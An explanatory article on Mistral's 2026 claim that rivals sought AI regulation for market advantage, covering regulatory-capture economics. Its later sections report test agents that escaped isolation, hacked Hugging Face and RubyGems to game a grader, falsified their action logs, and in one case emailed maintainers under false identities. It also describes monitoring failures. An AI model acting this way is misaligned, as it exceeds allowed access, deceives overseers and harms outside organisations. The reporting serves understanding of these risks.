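# Mistral's accusation that AI companies seek regulation for market advantage, September 2026

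## Mistral, the leading AI companies and the idea of regulatory capture

On 15 September 2026 the French artificial intelligence (AI) company Mistral accused others in its industry of using a period of alarm about AI to strengthen their market position. In a statement to the news agency AFP, Mistral said they were promoting regulations designed to favour them over their competitors, but it did not name any company. The statement came amid growing calls in the United States to slow AI development and regulate it. Estado de Minas reported in *Empresa de IA Mistral critica atores* (2026) that the American developers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind announced the same day that they were working on a body to oversee AI risks.

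Mistral described what economists call regulatory capture. They have debated for more than fifty years how often it happens and how to identify it.

### Mistral and the companies ahead of it

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, co-founded the company in Paris in 2023. It trains large language models, the kind of AI that produces text and software code, and its public chatbot is only a small part of its business. According to 24matins's *Mistral AI accélère sur l'IA d'entreprise et la souveraineté européenne* (2026), Mistral installs its models on the computers of large companies and public administrations, so customers don't have to send their data to someone else's servers. Investors valued it at more than €21 billion in September 2026, and the French state holds an indirect stake. According to eNCA's *Mistral AI not French president's 'personal project': CEO* (2026), observers consider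 it Europe's top developer of AI models.

Mistral is top in Europe but still some way behind the leading companies. Three weeks after the statement, it presented a new model, Large 4, with about a trillion parameters. Based on the company's own preliminary results, FrenchWeb's *MISTRAL veut peser dans l'industrie de l'IA* (2026) judged that the model could compete with Chinese open models on several tasks but did not match the best American systems. Le Monde Informatique's *Mistral a-t-il déjà perdu ou compris où se repositionner ?* was blunter, saying that the American companies had clearly outdistanced Mistral in the race for large models, especially since Anthropic released Claude Mythos.

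The leading AI companies are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Google, which makes the Gemini models, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. All three are frontier developers, meaning companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. Whether Mistral is also one depends on how strictly "near" is defined. The three are also incumbents, companies that already lead their market. The best figure for their lead comes from France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, which found in its *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026* that they together held more than 84% of the world market for AI agents in May 2026. Mistral was among the companies sharing the rest. An AI agent is an AI model that can take actions with software tools, such as running a program or working through a website, as well as produce text. The figure does not measure the whole AI industry,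 but most of the alarm in September was about agents.

Training a model means running it over a large amount of data and adjusting its parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that determine what it produces. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, written as a power of ten such as 10^26 (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). Lawmakers can use training compute, or a company's revenue or spending, to set a size threshold below which a rule does not apply.

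The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, or weights, so that others can run and modify it. Mistral has built much of its reputation on such models, though DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese companies now publish strong ones as well. A company that keeps its weights private can monitor how customers use a model and can withdraw it. A developer that has published the weights cannot do either with copies that others hold. A rule that requires monitoring or recall may therefore be easy for a closed developer to follow and impossible for an open one.

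The Autorité de la concurrence found in its *Opinion 24-A-05 of 28 June 2024* that open weights help other companies adapt and run models, but do little or nothing for a company that wants to train one from scratch. Such a company needs scarce chips, large datasets and people with rare skills, and the money to pay for them. Barriers to entry were therefore high before any lawmaker added to them. This makes the incumbents' market share poor evidence of regulatory capture, though it does show who would gain from it.

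### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture usually means shaping rules or regulators so that they serve the regulated companies instead of the public. *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (2023) takes a definition of this kind from the scholars Carpenter and Moss. The economist Ernesto Dal Bó allows a much wider definition, quoted in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), in which capture is the process by which special interests affect state intervention in any form. Nearly all successful lobbying, including Mistral's, would then count as capture, and the word would hardly be an accusation. An accuser who uses the narrower definition has to show that the public loses.

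Neither definition requires bribery or even bad faith, and *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that the process need not be corrupt. Officials who know little about a new technology turn for advice to those who know it well. *Law Proofing the Future* observes that in AI those are the dominant companies, which have their own interests in the answer. The problem is worse because the technology changes fast and resources are concentrated in a few companies.

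The classic account of regulatory capture is Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), which starts from the state's power to compel people, a power no company has. An industry with enough political influence can use that power for its own ends. It can ask for cash, limits on new competitors, measures against substitute products (butter producers wanted to suppress margarine), or fixed prices. Stigler asked why industries so often seek rules when they could ask for money. American quotas on imported oil, for example, cost consumers about $5 billion a year, while the industry would have been equally happy with $2.5 billion in cash. His answer was that a subsidy attracts new companies, which then take a share of it, whereas a barrier keeps them out. He concluded that every industry with enough political power will try to control entry, and that regulation is "as a rule" something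 an industry acquires and runs mainly for its own benefit.

His best example is the regulation of trucks in the early 1930s, when they were new competitors to American railroads. All the states limited trucks' size and weight. Texas and Louisiana set a payload limit of 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one. Road damage and safety can hardly explain the difference, since a heavy truck does the same damage whichever stations it visits.

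Stigler also compared the states statistically, but this evidence is weaker. Weight limits were looser where the average railroad haul was longer, which he attributed to railroads having less to fear from trucks over long distances. But Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, cite a rival explanation from Carpenter that long hauls may simply be more common in thinly populated states, where heavy trucks endanger fewer people. The correlation is therefore equally consistent with a captured legislature and a conscientious one. The Texas rule is far better evidence because it distinguished between trucks in a way that served the railroads and had no other apparent purpose.

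Carrigan and Coglianese think that Stigler's "as a rule" claims too much. Businesses often fight costly regulations and lose, and within a decade or so of the article the United States had deregulated airlines, trucking and natural gas, which is hard to reconcile with the theory that regulation protects incumbents. Small companies also have votes and sympathetic legislators, and Stigler found that they often have more weight in politics than in the market. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4% of their daily input and the largest only 3.8%. An AI law that exempts small developers would fit that pattern better than the one Mistral alleged.

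### Raising rivals' costs

Stigler mostly wrote about an industry that gains at the expense of everyone else. Mistral's complaint was about some AI companies gaining at the expense of others, which is closer to the theory in Salop and Scheffman's *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). The paper argues that a dominant company can gain by making its competitors' costs go up. The more familiar tactic is to cut prices below cost and outlast a competitor, which is expensive, especially for the company with the most sales. A company that raises its competitors' costs need not lose money, and it profits even if they survive, because competitors with higher costs produce less and charge more. One way to do this is through government rules. A mandatory product standard, Salop and Scheffman wrote, may shut out rivals "while being virtually costless to the predator".

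The strategy does not always pay. Their condition is that, with the dominant company's output held constant, the market price must rise by more than that company's own average cost. If ΔMC is the increase in the rivals' cost of producing one more unit, the price rise is

ΔMC ÷ [1 + d ÷ ((1 − s) × f)]

where s is the dominant company's market share, d is how strongly customers cut back when prices rise, and f is how strongly rivals expand when prices rise. Take some invented numbers: a share of 80%, d equal to 1 and f equal to 2. The bracket comes to 3.5, so a rule that adds €7 to the rivals' cost per unit raises the price by €2. The dominant company gains if complying costs it less than €2 per unit, and loses if it costs more. The formula also implies that when the rivals are already very small, burdening them moves the price very little.

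That last point leaves out companies that have not yet entered, so it does not by itself clear companies with 84% of a market. Much of the cost of AI safety rules is likely to be fixed, because an audit or a safety report costs roughly the same whether a developer has a thousand customers or a hundred million. A fixed cost makes some companies give up and others decide never to start, but it does not raise prices directly, because it does not change what it costs a rival to serve one more customer. *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation* (Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz, 1984) accordingly treats average cost as what matters for a potential entrant. In AI, the relevant companies would be those deciding whether to train a frontier model at all. If the rules have a size threshold, a developer below it pays nothing until it grows past the threshold.

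### Why a motive does not settle the matter

A rule is not necessarily bad because a company gains from it and supports it for that reason. Salop and colleagues point out that a regulation may raise both consumers' welfare and some producers' profits, and that these two explanations for it are often compatible. They also offer a test for ruling out the profit explanation, which is whether the rule could plausibly raise rivals' costs and bring in extra profit. If it could not, the pursuit of such profit cannot explain it. If it could, the rule might be self-serving, but it may still be well worth having.

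Most people would accept the example of drug approval. *Peltzman on Stigler on regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's point that proving a new medicine safe and effective is expensive, and that large, established companies can bear the expense far more easily than small innovators. The requirement weakens competition but may still leave patients better off on balance.

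Tobacco is a harder case, and closer to the dispute over AI. In June 2009 the United States Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration authority over tobacco products, with the support of Philip Morris, the market leader. In *Compromise or Capitulation?* (2009), Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks used the company's internal documents to show that it had planned for such a law for more than a decade. They argued that even a law that was perfect for public health would help Philip Morris, because regulation tends to keep a market as it is. But they judged the law by its provisions as well as by the company's motive. They approved of the large graphic warnings and the new limits on marketing to the young. They objected that the law exempted products already on sale by February 2007 from the approval that new ones would need, and that it gave the industry non-voting seats on the scientific committee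 that would advise the regulator. The exemption protects existing products against new ones, the seats give the companies influence over their own regulator, and neither has an obvious benefit for smokers' health.

Mistral's accusation contains two claims. The first is that certain companies had rules drawn up to favour themselves, and the second is that the rules would in fact favour them over competitors. Internal documents would be the best evidence for the first. The second depends on whom the proposals bind, what compliance costs and who would run the regulator. Even if both claims are true, a rule might prevent enough harm to justify the damage to competition. Opponents' motives also call for caution, since a company that expects to lose from a rule has an incentive to call it regulatory capture whether or not that is true.

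### The law in September 2026

The European Union adopted a general law on AI, the AI Act, in 2024. The Act requires providers of large generative models to keep technical documentation, to inform the companies that build on their models, and to have a policy for respecting copyright. Providers of free and open-source models with public parameters are exempt from the first two duties unless the model presents a systemic risk, but they must still have a copyright policy. The exemption has some value for a company like Mistral. The United States had no general federal law on AI. Some states had passed their own laws, aimed mainly at the largest developers, so the American calls for regulation were largely about national rules that Congress had yet to enact. European regulators were concerned about capture well before Mistral's statement. In its 2024 opinion, the Autorité de la concurrence urged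 the authorities that would enforce the AI Act to make sure that it did not hold back smaller companies and that the largest ones did not misuse it to their advantage.

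## What Mistral said between June and September 2026

Mistral made the accusation in one sentence of a longer statement. Much of the rest was about AI agents. Mistral accepted that the danger was real but had its own view of its source. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, had made a similar accusation in June and made a harsher one on 29 September.

### The statement of 15 September

The fullest published version is in AFP's Portuguese-language *Empresa de IA Mistral critica atores que buscam 'fortalecer sua posição'* (2026). Mistral acknowledged that AI models become powerful actors once they have some freedom to act and access to tools. In an agent, other software treats the model's output as an instruction, carries it out and passes the result back to the model, which then chooses its next step. This can go on for hundreds of steps with nobody checking them. The harm a mistake does depends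 largely on what the agent can access. An agent that can only read a folder of documents may misreport their contents, whereas one that holds the password to a payment system can lose the company's money.

Two weeks later, Mensch made the same point to the American business channel CNBC, saying that agents with a lot of tools "can go and do things that you do not expect" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *'A cover for the negligence'*).

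This puts the danger mainly in what surrounds the model, such as its tools and permissions. Three days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked developers to improve the models themselves more slowly. Both views are partly right, because permissions limit the harm a model can do, but a more capable model can do more with the same permissions and is more likely to find a way around them.

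Mistral also said that the risk was not only technical, because negligent deployment of agents had already had serious consequences in recent months. AFP quoted no examples, but there had been some, including an OpenAI agent that got into an Australian government website without permission. Only people can be negligent, for example by giving an agent too much access, and Mistral left open whether it meant the developers who build agents or the customers who deploy them. The difference matters for regulation because a rule for developers may do little about a careless customer.

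Mistral recommended suitable computing infrastructure, appropriate supervision and a strict separation of access rights. Separating access rights is an old idea in computer security. An agent that sorts customers' emails needs to read them, but it does not need the password to the accounts system. If it cannot access that system, an attacker cannot use a malicious email to trick it into moving money. Supervision catches some of the problems that separating access rights does not prevent, for instance by recording each step or requiring the agent to ask before deleting anything.

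This advice does not require anyone to slow down, and Mistral has a commercial interest in it. Mensch told CNBC that the company gives the businesses it works with monitoring systems for their agents. The advice is sensible for a bank or a ministry, but it does not help against someone who downloads an open-weight model to misuse it, because that person decides what the model can reach.

The wording of the accusation varies slightly between languages. Loeve, Howcroft and Ersen (2026), in *Europe’s AI firms, playing catch-up, challenge US calls for slowdown*, a Reuters report of 18 September, quote Mistral in English as accusing "some incumbents" of "pushing for regulation designed to favour them over competitors". AFP's Portuguese text has "alguns atores", some actors. Where Reuters has "consolidate", the French in Boursorama's *Appels à réguler l'IA* (2026) has "renforcer", to strengthen.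 "Actor" could mean almost anyone in the industry, including an investor or a start-up, while "incumbent" means an established company and "consolidate" implies that it already holds a strong position. The English version therefore comes closer to identifying OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but no published passage names a company, a bill or a proposal.

Readers could guess which companies Mistral meant from the three companies' joint announcement that day, but they could not be sure. Elon Musk of xAI had also agreed that development needed pacing, and people who wanted regulation did not all want the same rules. Any company that felt accused could therefore say that Mistral meant another company.

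The strongest word in the sentence is "designed", because it means that somebody intended the rules to hurt competitors. Neither AFP nor Reuters reported any evidence from Mistral of such an intention. Mistral did note, according to Loeve and colleagues, that the risks had already been clear for months, presumably to suggest that companies warning about them in September had some other motive. This is a weak argument. Leading developers had long warned that AI might threaten humanity's existence, according to the same Reuters report, so their warnings didn't start in September. And if the risks had become clear over the preceding months, that would also be an innocent reason for more people to be worried.

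AFP reported that some people in the industry accused Anthropic and OpenAI of seeking publicity, as both had filed confidential papers for stock market listings, each hoping for a valuation of nearly $1 trillion. This differs from Mistral's accusation because publicity would help the companies with investors whether or not any rule followed. OpenAI had also announced that it was postponing its listing because of concerns about AI safety, which makes publicity seem a less likely motive, since the delay would be expensive.

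### From "marketing of fear" to "negligence"

Mensch's suspicion of the large American companies goes back to Mistral's founding. On 12 May 2026 he testified under oath to a French parliamentary inquiry into the country's digital dependence. According to the official record, the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026), he said that he and his co-founders had worked for big American companies, had become convinced that an oligopoly (a market dominated by a few sellers) was forming, and had started Mistral to counter it. Publishing open models was part of the plan, and he called it a technique for decentralising the industry and displacing established companies.

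franceinfo's *Solidifier des monopoles* (2026) reported on 10 June that Mensch had denounced his American competitors' "marketing de la peur" (marketing of fear) and had talked of solidifying monopolies. OpenAI and Anthropic wanted rules for the industry, and Mensch believed they simply wanted to stop competitors from catching up.

He held this view three months before Amodei's essay and the plan for a standards body, so he did not invent it to answer them. But he also could not have based it on their contents.

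In July, Stan (2026) reported in *Mistral CEO* that Mensch was also urging businesses to use open models, arguing that providers of closed models keep their customers' data and compete with them. Stan remarked that the pitch "ends at Mistral's door". Mensch addressed businesses again in a post on X on 14 September. In AFP's translation, he told them not to slow down in designing and developing their own models and AI systems, and said there would be no apocalypse for them.

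The post came two days after Amodei's essay and turned the essay's subject into a joke about business, in which the company that stops building is the one that suffers. It does not seem to answer the safety argument. Two employees had recently left large AI developers over what they saw as a threat to humanity, and they presumably did not think a well-run software project would protect anyone from it.

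Mistral's statement the next day was far more sober. It granted that agents were dangerous, gave practical advice and kept the accusation to a sentence that named nobody. Mensch was less restrained two weeks later, on 29 September, when he told CNBC that the American debate had been "a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors". He still gave no names in the remarks that Constantin reports, but the word "competitors" made clear, as the statement had not, that he was accusing developers of carelessness, and not only the customers who used their agents.

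Mistral's charge had changed along with its tone. In June it said its competitors were exaggerating a danger to get rules that suited them. By late September it said they were causing a danger, and that the debate about safety covered it up. Holding both views is difficult without separating two kinds of risk, which Mensch seems to do. He takes seriously the damage that agents do when given too much access, but not the end of humanity. Journal du Net's *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA* (2026) reported on 9 October that he was still playing down apocalyptic risks.

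That position is coherent, and it helps explain how Mistral could say the risks had been clear for months while also describing fear as marketing. Its weakness is that the two kinds of risk may not be separate. Someone who fears a catastrophe can cite the same incidents as early, small examples of it.

The word "cover" also fits poorly with Amodei's proposal that companies submit to embedded evaluators, outside safety assessors with lasting, employee-like access. A company hiding negligence would risk exposure by letting them in, unless it could choose them or limit what they saw. The day before the interview, OpenAI had also cancelled the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, saying that it did not meet the company's safety standards. The cancellation was a setback for OpenAI and drew attention to a fault in its own product.

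If Mensch was right that the leading developers were negligent, that would be a good reason to regulate them more strictly and not to let them write the rules.

### Four claims to test

Mistral's published words do not explain how the rules would favour incumbents. Mensch's other remarks and those of critics who agreed with him suggest four ways in which they might:

1. Slowing every developer would freeze the present ranking.
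2. The incumbents would write the rules, or choose the people who enforce them.
3. Coordination among the incumbents would exclude their rivals.
4. The costs of compliance would fall harder on smaller companies.

All four are about effects, so none would show that anyone intended the result. They need different evidence, and some could be true while others are false.

In September several technology investors accused Anthropic of wanting the authorities to freeze a hierarchy that it led, according to AFP. This is close to what Mensch alleged in June. The French finance minister, Roland Lescure, told Reuters that he could "clearly see their self-interest" in making everyone behind them slow down.

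Whether a slowdown would have this effect depends on which companies it applies to. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leader scores 100 on some measure of capability and gains 4 points a month, while a follower scores 88 and gains 5. The follower catches up in a year. If a rule limits both to 2 points a month, the gap stays at 12 points for as long as the rule lasts. If the rule limits only the leader to 2 points, the follower catches up in four months. A slowdown that applied only to the most capable models would therefore help Mistral, at least until its own models reached that level.

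The example also assumes that the follower is gaining. A company that was falling behind would lose nothing if everyone had to keep the same distance. Mensch has consistently said that Mistral is gaining. In June, The Next Web quoted him as conceding that "we do not yet own the best language models", but he said that the company had constantly reduced the gap. In September he told CNBC that the American lead was "not extremely large" and that Mistral's next generation of models would close it very significantly. By 9 October, according to Journal du Net, he was saying that Mistral would catch up within months. These are forecasts from a chief executive who was raising money to buy more computing power, and the model Mistral presented that month did not match the best American systems. But if he is even roughly right, Mistral would lose a great deal from a general slowdown.

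Kristian Kersting, a professor of AI at the Technical University of Darmstadt, told Reuters that Amodei's proposals amounted to regulatory capture. He objected to a handful of large companies deciding what counts as dangerous and choosing their own inspectors. Relevant evidence includes who has a vote, who appoints and pays the inspectors, and whether a government can overrule them. Companies that write a standard will probably base it on what they already do, so complying will cost them little.

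Mensch had touched on the principle at the May hearing, while discussing military uses of AI. He told the Assemblée nationale that a company could not claim the legitimacy to define the ethical framework for itself, and that Mistral worked within one that had democratic legitimacy. Applied to safety, this would favour laws over industry standards. Amodei wanted both. Loeve and colleagues quote him as saying that companies should set standards voluntarily "in parallel with the regulatory route", because laws take time. Much would then depend on whether lawmakers later replaced the companies' standards or simply adopted them.

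Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver that would let leading developers work together on safety measures without breaking competition law. If they used it only to share a method for detecting dangerous behaviour in a model, and published the method, other companies would not be harmed. But those companies would lose a good deal if governments or large customers began to buy only from companies that met the group's standard, and the group decided who met it.

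This claim is in some tension with the one about the frozen ranking. If the leading companies agreed to slow down and left Mistral out, Mistral could continue at full speed and would gain from its exclusion. CNBC reported that Mistral had no plans to slow the development of its advanced models. The agreement would hurt Mistral only if the terms became binding on outsiders, or if the members shared something valuable that Mistral could not get elsewhere.

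**The cost of compliance.** Mensch himself made this claim about European law at the hearing in May. "Regulation favours the big players," he said, according to Paperjam's *Luxembourg held up as an example by Arthur Mensch*. He argued that the large American platforms have the money, lawyers and lobbyists to absorb the cost, while the fixed costs of European start-ups rise much faster. Part of his complaint was that the AI Act, copyright law and the European rules on data cover similar topics but each require different documentation.

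At the time, five of Mistral's approximately 1,000 employees worked on compliance. Mistral started with about fifteen people, so five compliance staff would have added a third to its workforce. But Mensch granted that the cost was manageable for a company worth €12 billion, as Mistral then was. His example therefore supports the claim for companies much smaller than his own. European legislators passed the laws in his example, and he did not need to suppose that any competitor had designed them.

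A size threshold would spare the smallest companies, but Ben Brooks, head of public policy at the German AI start-up Black Forest Labs, said that using arbitrary thresholds to enforce a gap between big labs and new entrants would "chill open innovation at or near the frontier". A threshold shifts the burden from new start-ups to growing companies that are about to cross it. By September, Mistral looked much more like a growing company than a new start-up, since its valuation was well above May's and it had bigger models on the way.

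## The AI agent incidents behind the charge of negligence

All four claims are about how new rules would affect competition. Whether the rules are worth having also depends on how dangerous AI is, and by mid-September 2026 there was a good deal of evidence on that question. Since April, agents run by OpenAI and Anthropic had gained access to the systems of several outside organisations, though nobody had intended them to.

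Mistral blamed the incidents on careless deployment, which it thought tighter access and better supervision would fix. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), by contrast, inferred from an attack on the company Hugging Face that more capable agents with the same faults could do catastrophic damage. The attack was one of his two reasons for wanting AI development to slow; the other was that AI had begun to speed up AI research.

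### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises, to test how well its models could break into software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, starting on 7 July, and switched off its usual cybersecurity filters to measure the models' full capabilities. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. About 95% of the agents that later took part in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

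The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts, which included the reasoning the models wrote out before acting. About 1,200 agents had improvised a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it. Many were stuck on exercises that could not be solved as set, and looked for a way to fool the program that would mark their work. About 700 of the agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, mostly to try to learn how that program worked.

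The agents did not need the attack even to cheat. They already had a way to produce the right answers, but they believed the marking program would also check how they had got them, which OpenAI's version did not do.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data. OpenAI added in a longer technical report that they also copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered the public models or datasets on its site. Amodei himself wrote that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal.

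Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to disclose the attack. When it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it knew that AI agents were responsible but not whose they were. The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the attack had affected its data. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to discover that the agents were their own. They told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public a day later.

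METR's report has some limits as evidence. OpenAI set its scope and could remove confidential details. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read most of the transcripts, and said it could not rule out that the model had misled it. The numbers of agents and messages are therefore more reliable than the percentages describing what the agents were trying to do.

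### RubyGems, Medicare and Anthropic

Two months earlier, on 11 May, agents attacked RubyGems, a public library of software packages for the Ruby programming language. They uploaded hundreds of malicious packages and tried to steal users' access keys, though nobody knows whether they got any. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign That Gained RCE on RubyDoc Servers* (2026) put the total for May at more than 2,000 packages. RubyGems stopped accepting new users for about four days, according to Slashdot's *Malicious OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign That Gained RCE* (2026).

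RubyGems reported the attack at once but did not know who was behind it. Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026) linked it to OpenAI on 11 September in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*. They worked mainly from the packages and had no access to the agents' reasoning, so they had to infer who was responsible. The inference looks sound, because many packages had "oai" in their name or author details, and the files they fetched resembled those sought by another group of agents that OpenAI had already admitted were its own. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI replied that the agents' tasks were benign. This is not very reassuring, since the agents were apparently looking up documents on the web, and they attacked a public service without any hacking exercise to prompt them.

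In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check 141,006 past test runs. It found three incidents, the earliest in April, in which its model Claude had got into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic published the results around the end of July, and the software developer Simon Willison quoted them at length. In one incident, Claude uploaded a malicious package to a public library for the Python language, and a security company lost some credentials when it installed the package to scan it. Anthropic had told Claude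 that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with its testing partner had left the connection open.

These dates matter for Mensch's remark that the safety debate was a "cover". RubyGems waited four months for an explanation and Australia about three. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, saw two possibilities, both bad: OpenAI had failed to find the attack in its own records, or it had found it and kept quiet. On 28 July, OpenAI said it had found no evidence of similar behaviour by other models or agents (Malwarebytes, 2026). Four weeks later, its technical report described agents from a second unreleased model taking over part of OpenAI's own research systems on 19 July. Either concealment or losing track of what its agents were doing would explain the contradiction. The second explanation is more likely, because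 OpenAI published the contradicting evidence itself, and it fits "negligence" better than "cover".

### What better controls would have prevented

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and noticed that agents were getting onto the internet. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents carried on until they overloaded an internal service on 4 July. OpenAI then discovered that the agents had gained administrator control of that service. The company shut it down, rebuilt it and let the tests resume on 7 July. The managers handling the problem had not understood that the agents were communicating with one another. The attack on Hugging Face began four days after the tests resumed.

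In May, OpenAI's staff saw the messages that agents had left each other. Willison (2026) was therefore too generous when he suggested in early August that a developer running thousands of tasks at once could easily miss a few agents doing this, though he meant it as an explanation and not an excuse.

Monitoring was the plainest failure. OpenAI used software on much of its other work that read its models' written reasoning and flagged dangerous behaviour, but did not use it on these tests. OpenAI estimated that the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. However, the estimate is for the late August version, which was running after OpenAI had studied the attack, so July's version might have done worse. An alert would also have helped only if somebody had acted on it, and nobody stopped the run on 27 June.

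The evidence on permissions is more mixed. Until early July many agents shared one set of credentials for the internal service, the kind of arrangement Mistral warned against. OpenAI removed the shared credentials from new work on 5 and 6 July, but by 8 July the agents had a new message board because they could all still write to the same place. Stricter separation might have stopped them. But OpenAI had tested the isolated environment they ran in, and they got out by finding previously unknown flaws, which can happen even when a company is careful about access.

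OpenAI also reported that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. That is the best evidence for Mistral's view, since the model stays the same and only the instructions and software change. A hundredfold drop would turn 700 attackers into seven, which could still be too many, because METR found that a single agent had discovered both the working credentials and the first way into Hugging Face's servers.

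In the Hugging Face and Anthropic cases, and apparently at RubyGems, the developers were training or testing the agents, not running them for customers, so "deployment" is the wrong word for much of what happened. Any negligence in these cases was therefore the developers' own. Rules that applied only to products on sale would not have covered it.

### What the models did with their access

Most people would blame an employee for using a stranger's password found on the internet, even though finding it gave the employee access. Amodei's case depends on the agents having done something similar, and METR's findings largely support him. Agents often wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task. Of 533 agents that had been active on the message board for some hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in anyway. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should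 continue." METR searched the transcripts and found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did.

At least a fifth of the agents showed an interest in falsifying the record of their own actions, and about 7% succeeded in small trials. They were nearly always trying to deceive the marking program, and METR found little sign of attempts to deceive people. In a separate incident in late July, an agent did try to deceive people. The British government's AI Security Institute was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 when an agent tried to get malicious code into a real software project. It created a second false identity to vouch for the code and emailed the project's maintainers under invented names. The attempt failed. The institute had deliberately given its agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters, so the controls were loose here as well, but the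 model's lying did not depend on that.

Training was part of the cause. OpenAI trains its models by rewarding successful attempts at a task, and some of the attempts it rewarded had involved cheating. It later reviewed a training run that helped produce the research model and found that the model had increasingly probed its surroundings for forbidden shortcuts as the run went on. The model also rarely gave up. Of the exercises that came up on the message board, 93% were among the 198 of ExploitGym's 898 that no model had ever solved. Better permissions might contain such a model, but they would not change how it behaves when it finds a gap.

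According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had already documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, not just OpenAI, in which agents acted against the intentions of developers or users.

Amodei still overstated a little when he called the agents "a fanatically devoted collective". Some did accept failing their own exercise to gather information for the rest, but others refused to take part. When one agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, another vetoed the idea as manipulative, and the first gave it up. The agents also got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause. They were trying to pass a test, and METR's account contains no sign that they wanted to damage anything.

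Amodei's forecast is harder to assess. He worried that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take control of computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. METR's report can't confirm or rule this out, because METR did not examine whether the agents would have done anything worse in other circumstances, or how their behaviour arose in training. The forecast assumes that models will become much more capable before developers correct the faults. OpenAI says it is now training models to stop when a task is broken and to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources. This training may prevent such a swarm if it works well and soon, but any remaining failures will come from more capable agents, and fewer of them would be needed to do serious harm.

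### Slowing down to repair the controls

OpenAI combined the two remedies by slowing down to put in place the access limits and supervision that Mistral recommended. In early August Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". It paused part of the training of its latest models, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold on 26 August. It also built stronger barriers between its agents and the internet and extended its monitoring to the tests that had lacked it. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

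Each remedy also makes up for a weakness in the other. A slower pace gives developers time to strengthen access limits before they have to restrict a more capable model, but it would not by itself have made anyone stop the run on 27 June.

A slowdown by the leading developers would also not affect models built by others. OpenAI expects many of these, including open ones, to reach comparable abilities soon, so companies like Hugging Face will need better defences whatever the leaders do. Open models can help with defence. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked its requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers.

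Mistral and Amodei mainly disagree about developers whose controls have not failed. Mistral's advice would let them continue at full speed, while Amodei wants the whole frontier to slow, arguing that the next model may defeat controls that held the last one. OpenAI took a position between them, writing of "pacing capabilities when needed to meet that standard", where the standard is that safeguards stay ahead of the risks. The events of June and July support at least OpenAI's position. OpenAI restarted its tests before it understood what had gone wrong. A rule requiring developers to show that their isolation and monitoring worked before continuing would have covered that decision, without requiring competitors with working controls to wait.

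## Anthropic's call to slow down and what the companies did next

In his essay of 12 September 2026, Amodei asked every frontier developer to improve its models more slowly, whether or not its own agents had attacked anyone. He wrote that Anthropic had long argued for regulation, even when critics called this hype or regulatory capture. Mistral made a similar accusation three days later.

### The essay of 12 September

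Amodei used "pacing" to mean that companies would take enough time to align each model (make it behave as people intend) and build safeguards around it, and that outside evaluators would confirm they had. He did not mean that companies would stop training models. Two months later, Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knew what pacing would mean in practice, and that as a result opponents accused its supporters of wanting things they did not want, and supporters promised benefits that might never come. The vagueness also affects Mistral's accusation, because slowing down could protect the leading company or make it lose its lead, depending on how it is done.

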